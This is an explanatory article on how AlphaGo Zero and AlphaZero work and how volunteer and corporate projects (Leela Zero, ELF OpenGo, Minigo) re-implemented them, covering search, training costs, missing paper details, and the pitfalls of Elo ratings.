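# Open re-implementations of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and other game-playing AI systems, and their effects on capability and scrutiny

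## The original systems and what outsiders had to rebuild

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described both in 2017. AlphaGo Zero played Go, an East Asian game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind published the method but not the code or the trained weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns. Outsiders who wanted to use, test or improve the programs had to re-implement them, which means writing them anew from the papers. Over the next few years, volunteers, hobbyists and other companies did so in projects such as Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo.

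AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both descend from AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo first trained on the moves of human experts, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on October 18. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero followed in December, in a preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

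The *Nature* paper's data availability statement lists two public collections of human games, but not the millions of games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. When the peer-reviewed paper on AlphaZero came out a year later, a post on DeepMind's website titled *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) offered downloads of the paper, a little over 300 chess and shogi games and the artwork, but no program or network.

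### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes as input a stack of 17 grids the size of the board. Eight grids show the current player's stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight show the same for the opponent, and the last shows whose turn it is. The history matters because Go forbids certain repetitions, which can't be detected from the current position alone. The input passes through a long series of convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small areas of the board, and the network then splits into two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). The value head estimates the outcome for the player to move as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

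The program chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), guided by the network, through the most promising lines of play, rather than simply playing the policy head's top-ranked move. The search starts at the current position and follows moves it has already considered until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, producing move probabilities and a value estimate. The search uses the probabilities as starting weights for the moves from there, and the value estimate to update the average for every move on the path. One such pass is a visit, also called a simulation, playout or rollout in the papers. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 visits for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.

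At every step down the tree the search has to pick a move, and it does so with a rule called PUCT. In position s it takes the move a with the highest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, so it favours moves that have turned out well so far. U(s, a) is an exploration bonus. P(s, a) is the policy head's probability for the move, which steers the early search towards moves with high probability. N(s, a) counts the visits to the move and N(s) counts the visits to all moves in the position, so the bonus shrinks as the move is visited and slowly grows while the search visits other moves. The constant c sets the weight of exploration relative to results.

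Changing that constant can change which move the search visits next. Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.30. Move B has a policy probability of 0.1, three visits and an average value of 0.10. With c at 1.5, A scores about 0.42 and B about 0.48, so the next visit goes to B. With c at 0.5, A scores about 0.34 and B about 0.23, so it goes to A.

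When the search ends, the program converts the visit counts into move probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's policy probabilities at the root of the tree, with a weight of 25% for the noise and 75% for the network, so that every legal move has some chance of being tried. To save computation, it resigns games it judges lost. It plays one game in ten to the end regardless, and uses these games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations are in games it could have won.

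Each position from these games goes into storage with two labels: π, the probabilities that the search arrived at, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the value estimate v and the real result. An estimate of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.16 if the player wins and 2.56 if the player loses. The second term, a cross-entropy summed over all moves, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities p match those of the search. The third term, with λ set to 0.0001, penalises large weights to discourage the network from memorising its training examples.

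The second term drives the improvement. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network learns to predict the results of a 1,600-visit search, and the next search starts from those better predictions. Search still made a large difference at the end of training. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, the finished network played slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo without search, but was the strongest program with it.

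Training drew batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 1,000 steps. Each checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far, and it replaced that network and began generating the next games only if it won more than 55% of them. This rule, called gating, requires a margin above 50% to filter out luck. A new network of exactly equal strength would pass in roughly one attempt out of fifty.

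AlphaZero dropped gating, the test games a new network had to win before it was used for self-play. Silver and colleagues instead updated a single network continually and always used its latest weights. This avoided the wait for test results but also removed a safeguard against bad updates. ELF OpenGo later went without gating too, while KataGo kept a version of it. The other changes made the method more general. AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the chance of a win, because chess and shogi have draws. It also doesn't use the rotations and reflections of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training examples from each position. It used 800 visits per move in training and almost the same settings for all three games. In the final evaluation, it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, and won 61% of its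 Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

### What the training cost

DeepMind generated AlphaZero's games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that Google designed for neural networks, and trained the network on 64 newer ones. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper on KataGo, gives the usual figure for the whole Go run, about 41 TPU-years, or the work that one TPU would do in 41 years.

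The figure of 41 TPU-years is second-hand and best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It corresponds to 5,000 chips running for three days, which differs from DeepMind's own figures. The preprint gives 34 hours for Go, or about 19 TPU-years. The later version in *Science*, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), gives 13 days, or about 178 TPU-years. The two papers seem to describe different runs, since AlphaZero overtook the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 8 hours in the preprint and after 30 hours in the *Science* paper.

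The *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero gives the hardware used to train the network, 64 graphics processors (GPUs), but not the hardware used to play the games, which probably took more computing power. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is roughly 12 years of continuous play, or some 1,500 searches running in parallel for three days. The stronger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games, with a network twice as deep.

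In *Science*, Silver and colleagues compared running a network on a first-generation TPU with running it on a Titan V, a high-end graphics card that individuals could buy. Repeating DeepMind's exact method on one such card would have taken decades. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn the game by itself, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

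Training a strong Go program now takes far less computing power than it did, partly because of methods that DeepMind did not use. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program from scratch on seven GPUs in five months, without using search during training. They report that it plays at about the level of the original AlphaGo, well below AlphaGo Zero.

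### What the papers left out

A reader with enough hardware would still have had to guess. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, the account of Facebook's re-implementation, compared the settings of the two DeepMind systems with their own and put a question mark wherever they found the papers silent or ambiguous. The main rows look like this:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
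| PUCT constant | ? | ? |
| Virtual loss constant | ? | ? |
| Visits per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 |
| Recent games available for training | 500,000 | ? |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Hardware for self-play | ? | 5,000 TPUs |
| Hardware for training | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs |
| Gating | 55% win rate | none |

The PUCT constant is c in the formula above. Silver and colleagues tuned their search settings with an automatic optimiser, using a network from a preliminary run, but did not publish the resulting value of c. Tian and colleagues chose 1.5 after preliminary experiments, and Wu used 1.1.

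Virtual loss helps a search run faster in parallel threads, which would otherwise all follow the same path because they apply the same rule to the same numbers. While one thread explores a move, the search counts that move as having already lost some games there, which steers the other threads elsewhere until the real result arrives. The constant is the number of losses added. If it is too small, the threads still crowd together, and if it is too large, they explore moves not worth visiting.

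The third unknown is the size of AlphaZero's replay buffer, the pool of recent games from which training draws its positions. A network trained on a small pool may overfit by memorizing those games, while a large pool includes more games by older, weaker networks. Tian and colleagues copied AlphaGo Zero's buffer size of 500,000 games.

The table omits one further ambiguity in the *Nature* paper. AlphaGo Zero plays the most visited move after move 30, but the paper does not make clear whether the training label also changes at that point. A re-implementer has to choose whether to train the network on the full distribution of visits over all moves or only on the most visited move. ELF OpenGo used the full distribution throughout.

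A competent team can close each of these gaps by experiment, but each experiment requires a training run, and the team has to resolve all the gaps at once. If a program plays badly, it may have a wrong constant, a bug, or too little training, and the papers don't explain how to tell which. Tian and colleagues judged that the lack of code and models, together with the cost, made the approach "very difficult, if not impossible, to reproduce, study, improve upon, and extend". Silver and colleagues added pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, to the *Science* paper in December 2018, but by then Leela Zero was a year old and Facebook had already trained its first strong network.

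### Elo ratings

Nearly every claim about the strength of these programs is a claim about Elo, a rating scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If A and B are the ratings of two players, the first one's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A player with a lead of 200 points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A lead of 400 points means about 91%. (The *Nature* paper prints the formula with the exponential function where the 10 should be. A 200-point lead would then be worth only 62%, which contradicts the 75% that the same paper gives elsewhere.)

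Elo ratings work well within one group of players that meet under the same conditions. Silver and colleagues used them to measure the effects of their design choices. On identical training data, a newer type of layer added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, and combining the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. In their final tournament, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, and the version that beat Lee Sedol had 3,739.

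Those numbers cannot be compared with ratings from another group. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool would leave all the predictions unchanged. Each pool therefore needs an anchor, a player whose rating is fixed in advance, and different projects chose different anchors. Thinking time, hardware and the game itself also affect ratings. Strong chess players draw often, which pushes their ratings closer together than those of Go players.

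Ratings are even less reliable when they come from self-play. Suppose a project tests each new network only against the one before it, and each scores 60%. Every step adds 70 points, so after ten steps the newest network is rated 700 points above the first, which implies that it would beat it 98% of the time. But nobody has played that match, and the newest network may only have learned the weaknesses of its immediate predecessors. Tian and colleagues also found that the same training run earned a higher rating when they compared checkpoints at shorter intervals. For part of that run, comparing all the checkpoints with one another showed the network getting weaker, but the self-play rating did not fall. DeepMind was aware of the problem and included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculation to keep AlphaGo's ratings from being unrealistically high.

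### What "open" can mean

A paper is the least that a developer can release. It lets others understand a method and try to write their own version, but they have to take the results on trust. Code supplies every value marked with a question mark in the table above, because a program cannot run with its constants missing, but outsiders still have to pay for the training.

AlphaZero used thousands of chips to learn Go, but only a single machine with four to play it. Anyone with the trained network's weights and a program to run them can therefore skip the training and play against the network, analyse games with it, or test it on strange positions to look for mistakes. For most players and many researchers, the weights are the most important thing to release.

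A series of checkpoints also shows how a network developed during training. Silver and colleagues observed that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn these capturing sequences, which can run across the whole board, among their first lessons. Outsiders could read about this but could not examine it until somebody trained another network and saved checkpoints along the way.

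Game records let an outsider train new networks without generating any games. They also allow fair comparisons between network designs, because each design can learn from the same data. DeepMind used two million stored games this way to test its network designs. Training tools distribute games over many computers, collect the results and handle machine failures. Mistakes in these tools can damage the network. Tian and colleagues warn of an easy mistake in gating. If a server requests 1,000 test games and counts the first 400 to finish, the sample favours short games, which biases the win rate.

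Re-implementing a method means writing a program that follows its published description, while reproducing a result means reaching the same strength with comparable effort. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues reported that independent runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength. This is good evidence that the training is repeatable with DeepMind's code on DeepMind's machines, but it could not show whether the description was sufficient for anyone else. Outsiders who followed the description could not play against the original, so they could measure their programs only through other opponents and published ratings. Tian and colleagues therefore call their network only "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's.

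Releasing a system openly does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce it. Facebook released the weights of its first strong Go network, which it had tested against professional players, so anyone can check how well it plays. But nobody, including Facebook, can repeat the training, because the team changed the code during it.

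## Leela Zero: repeating AlphaGo Zero on volunteers' computers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a paper on a later offshoot, gives the date as October 25, 2017. Pascutto had already written a chess engine, Sjeng, and a Go program, Leela, which learned from the games of strong human players. Leela Zero started with only the rules and closely followed DeepMind's *Nature* paper. Anyone could use and change its code, but it came without the trained weights that make such a program strong. In the README that accompanies the code, Pascutto warned that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware and invited readers to share the work.

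Pascutto wanted to find out whether a distributed effort could repeat DeepMind's results, he said in the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018). He also thought DeepMind had left Go players with very little. AlphaGo had beaten the best humans, but players had only a few of its games to study, he told China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018).

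### The 1,700-year estimate

Pascutto worked out the figure two days after DeepMind's announcement. He explained in *Zero performance*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, that he had rebuilt the larger of the paper's two networks, which has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers each (Pascutto, 2017). He timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a fast consumer graphics card of the day.

The card evaluated 2,000 batches of eight positions in 93 seconds, or about 172 positions a second. A move in self-play needs 1,600 evaluations, so it takes 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. A 200-move game takes 31 minutes. DeepMind's longer run produced 29 million games, which would take this card about 1,700 years.

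He had first guessed seven years, because the paper mentions 64 GPUs, and one GPU would need about seven years to do what 64 GPUs do in 40 days. He asked the list whether he had missed a factor of 100. Another member pointed him to a report that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, which would explain the gap, since the 64 GPUs had only trained the network.

The replies also suggested starting smaller. Álvaro Begué, another programmer, proposed 20 blocks instead of 40 and half as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, which would cut the work by a factor of eight. Pascutto added that 400 visits per move would probably do, which saves another factor of four. Together these changes reduce 1,700 years to about 53. Dividing both figures by the number of machines gives the following times for 29 million games:

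| Machines | Full-size network, 1,600 visits | Smaller network, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 years | 53 years |
| 10 | 170 years | 5 years |
| 80 | 21 years | 8 months |
| 500 | 3.4 years | 6 weeks |

Pascutto expected about ten volunteers, or 80 with a lot of luck, but far more joined when the public effort began on November 10. By April 2018 about 500 were connecting every day, and the number online at once had never fallen below 200, according to Xinhua.

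The table overstates what the volunteers could do, because it assumes that every one of them owns a GTX 1080 Ti and runs it day and night. Pascutto estimated that the project was probably several hundred times slower than AlphaZero. Adding machines also can't eliminate the wait between generations of the network, because the next network needs games played by the current one, and each game takes half an hour or more on a home computer.

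A small network also stops improving at a lower level than a large one. Pascutto therefore kept every game record, so that when progress stalled, the project could train a larger network on the stored games and continue from there.

### One game through the system

Volunteers downloaded and ran a program called AutoGTP. It connected to the server, got the network it needed and played games in the background, uploading the result after each one. Volunteers could stop contributing by closing the window.

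Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them. The self-play games had no such step. A user in the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* explained that the program counted every stone still on the board, so the network had to learn to capture dead stones before the game ended.

As in AlphaGo Zero, Leela Zero's training data paired each position with the search's move probabilities, π, and the game's result, z. In its text format, a game took up roughly a megabyte before compression.

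The server trained a candidate network on the collected games. The candidate then had to pass the same gating test as in AlphaGo Zero, normally over about 400 games with a pass mark of 55%. If it passed, the volunteers' computers switched to it.

Self-play suits home computers because each game is independent of the others. A client downloads the weights once, can then run for half an hour without contacting the server, and sends back a small file. A slow computer returns its games later, and if an owner switches a computer off, the project loses only one unfinished game.

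Training is harder to split among volunteers because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A 40-block network with 256 filters has about 47 million weights, which take up about 190 megabytes. If volunteers shared the training, each would have to send corrections of about that size at every step, unless the project found a way to compress them. A home connection that uploads ten megabits a second would take two and a half minutes to send corrections that Pascutto's card could calculate in 16 seconds.

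One server could keep up with the training. Pascutto calculated that his single graphics card could do the 1,000 training steps between two checkpoints in four and a half hours, but would need eight and a half days to play 400 test games. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes the same division of labour in Leela Chess Zero, the chess offshoot, where volunteers generate the games and a central server trains the network on them, so the project needs no large cluster in one place.

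Anonymous volunteers can also send bad games, whether through faulty hardware, an outdated client or malice. Gating gave some protection against damaged games, because any weak candidate they produced would lose its test match and never generate games of its own. But gating could not catch a mistake in the shared code, because it would affect both players in a test match. Wu reports that bugs slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of the run, though the networks kept improving.

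The test matches were noisy. In *LZ's progression*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, users discussed matches run on their own computers (roy7, Vargo and And). Vargo played the same two networks against each other in three 400-game matches, and one of them scored 33%, 39% and 39%. Differences of that size are about what chance produces in 400 games. In August 2019 a user named And posted two log entries in the same thread, apparently for the same official match (And, 2019). The candidate had passed with 55.08% after 708 games but failed with 53.95% after 923.

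### The course of the run

The first network the project distributed, in November 2017, had a single layer with eight filters. The project switched to larger networks whenever progress slowed. Within a few months Leela Zero overtook Pascutto's older program, Leela, and then every other public Go program. By April 2018 it had beaten many professionals on the Chinese platform Yike Weiqi, including national champions, though it also made what Xinhua called very amateurish mistakes. Pascutto attributed these to the program having no built-in human knowledge to fill gaps in its play.

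On May 2, 2018, Facebook released the weights and code of ELF OpenGo, which had beaten a Leela Zero network from the previous week by 198 games to 2. ELF's network was larger, with 20 blocks to Leela Zero's 15. Both teams had followed the same paper so closely that Leela Zero's users could load ELF's weights into their own program. One user reported in *LZ's progression* (2018) that ELF's network won 93% of its games against network #132, Leela Zero's latest promoted network at about that time.

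At various points in the run, Leela Zero's developers also trained it on games played by ELF's networks. Wu thinks this probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have alone. A sudden jump in rating in May 2018 fits this view. Within a few days of ELF's victory over network #132, the project had reached #136, with a self-play rating 150 points higher.

ELF also intensified a debate about network size. In *Leela Zero progress thread*, a discussion on the Online-Go forum, one user argued that a 15-block network had no chance of catching up. According to the same thread, the move to 20 blocks brought no immediate gain, but two promotions followed. By then someone had trained a 40-block network on a mixture of ELF's and Leela Zero's games that was about as strong as the second version of ELF. It ran at half the speed of the 20-block network, so the project first used its games as training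 data and later adopted the 40-block size for self-play.

By network #200, in January 2019, the main series had 40 blocks. Given the same thinking time, #200 beat #157, the last 15-block network in the series, by 17 games to 3. But a user called bjiyxo had been training new 15-block networks outside the main series, and the best 15-block network that Vargo tested lost two matches to #200 by only 11 games to 9. Because it was smaller, it ran faster and could make about 5,000 visits per move in those games, while #200 made 1,600. Pascutto had put the networks and games in the public domain, so volunteers could train networks like these without permission. Strong small networks also mattered to ordinary players, because few of them owned the hardware to run a large network quickly.

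At 11.4 million self-play games, Leela Zero had a self-play rating of about 13,400, but this rating is a poor measure of its strength. A 55% win rate in a test match corresponds to 35 Elo points, so the 53 promotions from #174 to #227 should have added over 1,800 points. Extensive tests linked in June 2019 put the true gain since #174 at about five points per network, or some 265 in all. Self-play usually inflates ratings, and a series of promotions also favours candidates that got lucky in their match.

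Users still saw Leela Zero's 40-block networks lose games because of ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero also learned late. But Wu found that the last several networks he tested, up to #225, were well ahead of ELF when both had 1,600 visits per move. The comparison somewhat favours Leela Zero, since its networks were by then twice as deep as ELF's and each visit took more computing power.

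The project shut down its training server on February 15, 2021, after three years and three months. Its website directed visitors to the offshoot SAI and to KataGo. According to KataGo, its own volunteer effort was still producing new networks in 2026.

### Techniques that others adopted

Re-implementing the program in public exposed gaps and small flaws in DeepMind's design, and other projects took over several of the solutions.

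The PUCT rule needs the average value of the positions reached through a move, but a move that the search has never tried has no average. The program has to assume one, and Go programmers call this assumption the first-play urgency. If it is too high, the search will try every legal move once before looking deeper. On an empty board that uses up 362 visits, nearly all of a 400-visit search. Pascutto raised the problem in his first exchange on the mailing list. Leela Zero's solution was to start from the value of the current position and subtract a penalty. Wu uses this version in KataGo:

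assumed value = V − 0.2 × √P

V is the value of the current position, and P is the total policy probability of the moves already tried. If V is 0.30 and P is 0.64, an untried move starts at 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14. The penalty grows as the search tries moves to which the network assigns high probability, so the search becomes less likely to visit the rest.

The second technique changes how the program chooses its move at the end of a search. AlphaGo Zero plays the move with the most visits, but sometimes the search finds a better move too late to give it the most visits. In 2019 Jonathan Roy published experiments with a different rule, the lower confidence bound, on Leela Zero's issue tracker. The program takes each move's average value, subtracts a margin for uncertainty that shrinks with the number of visits, and plays the move with the highest result. Suppose the margin is 1/√n for n visits.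 A move with 1,000 visits and an average of 0.20 then scores 0.17, and one with 400 visits and an average of 0.30 scores 0.25, so the program plays the less visited move. A move with four lucky visits and an average of 0.60 scores only 0.10. Wu used the rule for both sides in his test matches because it makes the programs stronger.

KataGo also copied the practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it during the run. Leela Zero also corrected a flaw in how AlphaGo Zero indicates whose turn it is, which is with an input grid filled with ones for Black and zeros for White. Convolutional layers treat everything outside the board as zeros, so the network can detect the board's edge from this grid when Black is to move but not when White is. Leela Zero has a separate grid for each colour, one of which is always full of ones, so it takes 18 input grids instead of 17.

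### Whether it replicated AlphaGo Zero

Pascutto wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, that Leela Zero had replicated the research. Wu also calls it a replication, and *Impartial Games* (2022) credits Leela Zero and similar projects with having "replicated and extended" AlphaZero's core principles.

The claim is fair for the method. Leela Zero has the same kind of network, search and gating as AlphaGo Zero, and differs only in small ways, such as the extra input grid and the first-play urgency penalty. An outsider could evidently build a working program from the paper despite its gaps.

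The best evidence that AlphaGo Zero's result can be reproduced comes from Leela Zero's first six months, before ELF's release, when it learned only from its own games. It reached professional strength in that time on independent code and hardware. This supports DeepMind's central claim that a program can reach that level from random play without human examples. It does not confirm AlphaGo Zero's final strength, and the 198–2 loss to ELF shows that Leela Zero still had much room to improve.

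The later networks were much stronger, but they are weaker evidence about DeepMind's method. ELF's games added no human knowledge, because ELF had also learned only from self-play, but they did benefit from Facebook's far larger computing resources. Wu did not try to include Facebook's computation in his estimate for Leela Zero's training. The project also followed a different schedule from AlphaGo Zero, which trained its 40-block network for 40 days, while Leela Zero went through several network sizes over more than three years. Leela Zero's final strength therefore can't show what volunteers would have achieved alone, or whether DeepMind's method works as efficiently as the paper reports. Nobody can now repeat Leela Zero's training from the complete record, because hosting problems have taken some of its games offline.

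## ELF OpenGo and Minigo: rebuilding with a company's hardware

Facebook built ELF OpenGo, and a group of Go enthusiasts, including Google employees, built Minigo on computers that Google provided. Running on company hardware, both re-implementations could train a network from scratch in about two weeks. Their developers could therefore repeat the training with a different setting and see what changed, which Leela Zero's volunteers could rarely do.

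### Facebook's first network and its matches

Facebook's researchers started work in early 2018, using ELF, the company's existing software for training game-playing programs. By April they had a 20-block network, which they call the prototype, and tested it against four professionals: Kim Ji-seok (ranked 3rd in the world), Shin Jin-seo (5th), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). Each played five games, and the program won all 20.

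The conditions favoured the humans. The program ran on a single GPU, searched for 50 seconds per move (about 80,000 visits) and did not search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had unlimited time. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest lasted more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them significantly more for a win.

Twenty straight wins are good evidence that the program was much stronger than the professionals. If they had had a 14% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 20 only about one time in 20, so their real chance was probably lower, which would put the program at least 300 Elo points ahead. It still had weaknesses. Tian and colleagues report that its value estimate sometimes dropped suddenly in mid-game, when a professional had found a flaw but could not hold on to the advantage.

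Facebook first announced a score of 200–0 against Leela Zero's network of April 25, 2018. A day later Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, corrected this to 198–2. Leela Zero's developers had alerted them to a problem with the match, and they found that a flaw in their setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. A longer series against the same network, with 50 seconds a move for both sides, ended 980–18. Turning the Elo formula around gives the difference in rating:

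400 × log₁₀(980 / 18) ≈ 694

Tian and colleagues round this to 700. The shorter match would give about 800, but two more losses would have lowered that to 676. A rating based on such one-sided results is not very reliable without many games.

### The second training run

The team had trained the prototype with a mixture of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's procedures and changed the code along the way, so it could not repeat the run. It therefore trained a new network from random weights, following AlphaZero closely. In about 16 days, 2,000 GPUs generated 20 million games and eight more trained the network on 1.5 million batches of 2,048 positions each. If all the GPUs ran throughout, the run took about 88 GPU-years. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo later reduced the computation needed for a strong Go program about 40-fold.

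GPUs are inefficient when they evaluate one position at a time, so Facebook ran 32 self-play workers on each GPU to supply up to 128 positions at once. Each GPU then played about one move a second, compared with 2.5 for one of DeepMind's TPUs. But each game now took around an hour, while the training machine produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes.

AlphaGo Zero's procedure fitted this hardware badly, because the self-play machines had to wait for test matches and abandon unfinished games whenever a new network passed. Facebook switched to AlphaZero's procedure and let each game continue with the newest network, so several networks could play parts of the same game. The change increased self-play more than fivefold. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues trained a small network for 12 hours under each procedure, and the one trained AlphaZero's way won 100–0. Because the two networks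 had equal training time but not equal numbers of games, the result shows how much waiting slowed training on these machines, not that test matches make each game less useful.

Facebook also tested two of the constants that DeepMind had left out. A PUCT constant of 1.5 produced a stronger network than 0.5 or 5. The team chose a virtual loss of 1. Against that setting, a value of 0.1 won 22% of games and 2 won 32%, while 0.5 did about equally well.

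### Swings in strength and Nash averaging

During the second run, Tian and colleagues played successive checkpoints against the prototype and two weaker versions of it. Win rates rose overall but swung widely from one checkpoint to the next, even against the version that played at an advanced amateur level. The swings continued after the team cut the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) to a tenth and later a hundredth of its original value. DeepMind's papers had not reported such swings.

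In *Results*, its public log of training runs, the Minigo team also noted a very large variation between successive networks, which seemed to grow as training went on. The two teams used separate code and different hardware, so the method is a more likely cause than a bug in either program. The newest network is not always the best. Facebook compared checkpoints with each other and took its final network from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million.

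To find the losses of strength that self-play Elo hides, Tian and colleagues used Nash averaging, a rating method that David Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Every checkpoint plays every other one. Imagine then that two people each pick a checkpoint to play for them, and may pick at random with any probabilities they like. At a Nash equilibrium, neither could do better by changing those probabilities. The rating of checkpoint i is its average result against an opponent drawn from the equilibrium:

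n(i) = Σ p(j) × log( w(i, j) / (1 − w(i, j)) )

Here p(j) is the equilibrium probability of checkpoint j, and w(i, j) is the share of games that i wins against j. The logarithm is zero for an even match and negative if i loses more often than it wins.

Suppose network B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. Self-play Elo compares each network only with the one before it, so it rates C 140 points above A, although C usually loses to A. The equilibrium gives each network a probability of one third. Each network's results against the other two cancel out, so all three get a rating of zero.

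Nash averaging of checkpoints 50,000 steps apart showed a clear decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000. It is the better measure, but comparing 30 checkpoints takes 435 pairings instead of 29.

### Ladders and the value of more search

Facebook used its saved checkpoints to track how well the network handled ladders during training. In a ladder, a single stone far ahead can decide whether the chased stones escape. Tian and colleagues collected 100 such positions from games that the prototype had played on a public server for Go programs. The error rate on these positions usually fell while the learning rate stayed the same, rose after each cut and then fell again, but it never reached zero. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

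Facebook AI Research (2019) attributed the difficulty to the low probability that the network gives a long sequence of correct moves. If it gives each correct move a probability of 90%, it gives a whole 30-move ladder only about 4%. (This simplifies the search, which also uses the values it finds.) A human beginner can recognise the pattern and extend it across the board, whereas the network probably has to learn each additional length separately. In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides on the project, Tian answered "No" to the question of whether the team had solved ladders. He thought the program was still strong because it chose moves that avoided them.

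More search helped in ordinary positions too. Tian and colleagues had the final network play itself with one side making twice as many visits. That side won 80–90% of its games as White but only 55–75% as Black, and Black's advantage nearly vanished at the highest visit counts, perhaps because White also receives 7.5 points for moving second. A match between two copies of one network may exaggerate the benefit, since the deeper search covers everything its opponent has considered. The team therefore repeated the test with the prototype against the final network and again found a gain of around 200 Elo. Extra search would not help a network that already judged every position correctly. The team concluded that the size of the network was limiting the program.

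After 125,000 steps, less than a tenth of the run, the network predicted about 46% of human professionals' moves. Its predictions hardly improved after that, though its play kept getting stronger.

### Minigo's search for the missing details

Minigo's developers describe it in the README as an independent project with no connection to DeepMind, although Google provided some of its resources. They built on MuGo, Brian Lee's version of the original AlphaGo. Two of the people who presented Minigo publicly in 2018, Andrew Jackson and Josh Hoak, worked at Google. The developers wanted readable code that followed DeepMind's papers as faithfully as possible, and said that producing the strongest program was not a goal.

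Minigo began in November 2017 on the small 9×9 board, with about 1,000 processor cores and no GPUs. Jackson and Hoak explain in their slides, *Minigo*, that they moved to GPUs because an ordinary processor managed 7.7 search steps a second and a GPU managed 250. The first run contained serious mistakes, including in batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers, but the program still improved quickly to reasonable human play.

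That success made the code harder to test, because learning doesn't show that a program is correct if a broken one can learn too. Facebook's team had a similar experience when it accidentally reduced the weight of the policy term in the loss to 1/362. The network still reached the level of a good amateur, then almost stopped improving. On the full board, Minigo's mistakes did more harm. In one run the learning-rate schedule was wrong by a factor of ten, and in the next a bug in new data-handling code meant the network was in effect training on noise.

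Resignation caused problems in both projects. If a program underestimates its chances, it resigns games it could have won, trains on those results and then underestimates its chances even more. In Facebook's second run, the network overestimated White's chances early on, and Black resigned too soon. The team corrected this by training on equal numbers of wins for each colour. Minigo at first played only 5% of its games to the end as a check, then 20%, and then 10%, the figure in DeepMind's paper. The developers came to think that 20% had filled the training data with late positions in which the winner was already obvious. One of them had also shown that wrong results in just 5% of the examples considerably damaged the value head.

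In July 2018 Minigo moved to about 600 TPUs and played 14 million games in two weeks. The best network beat every professional who tried it, but it lost to the best network Leela Zero had produced before it started using ELF's games. A second run of 22 million games produced a better network that was still weaker than Leela Zero and ELF. By then the developers had few differences from the paper left to eliminate.

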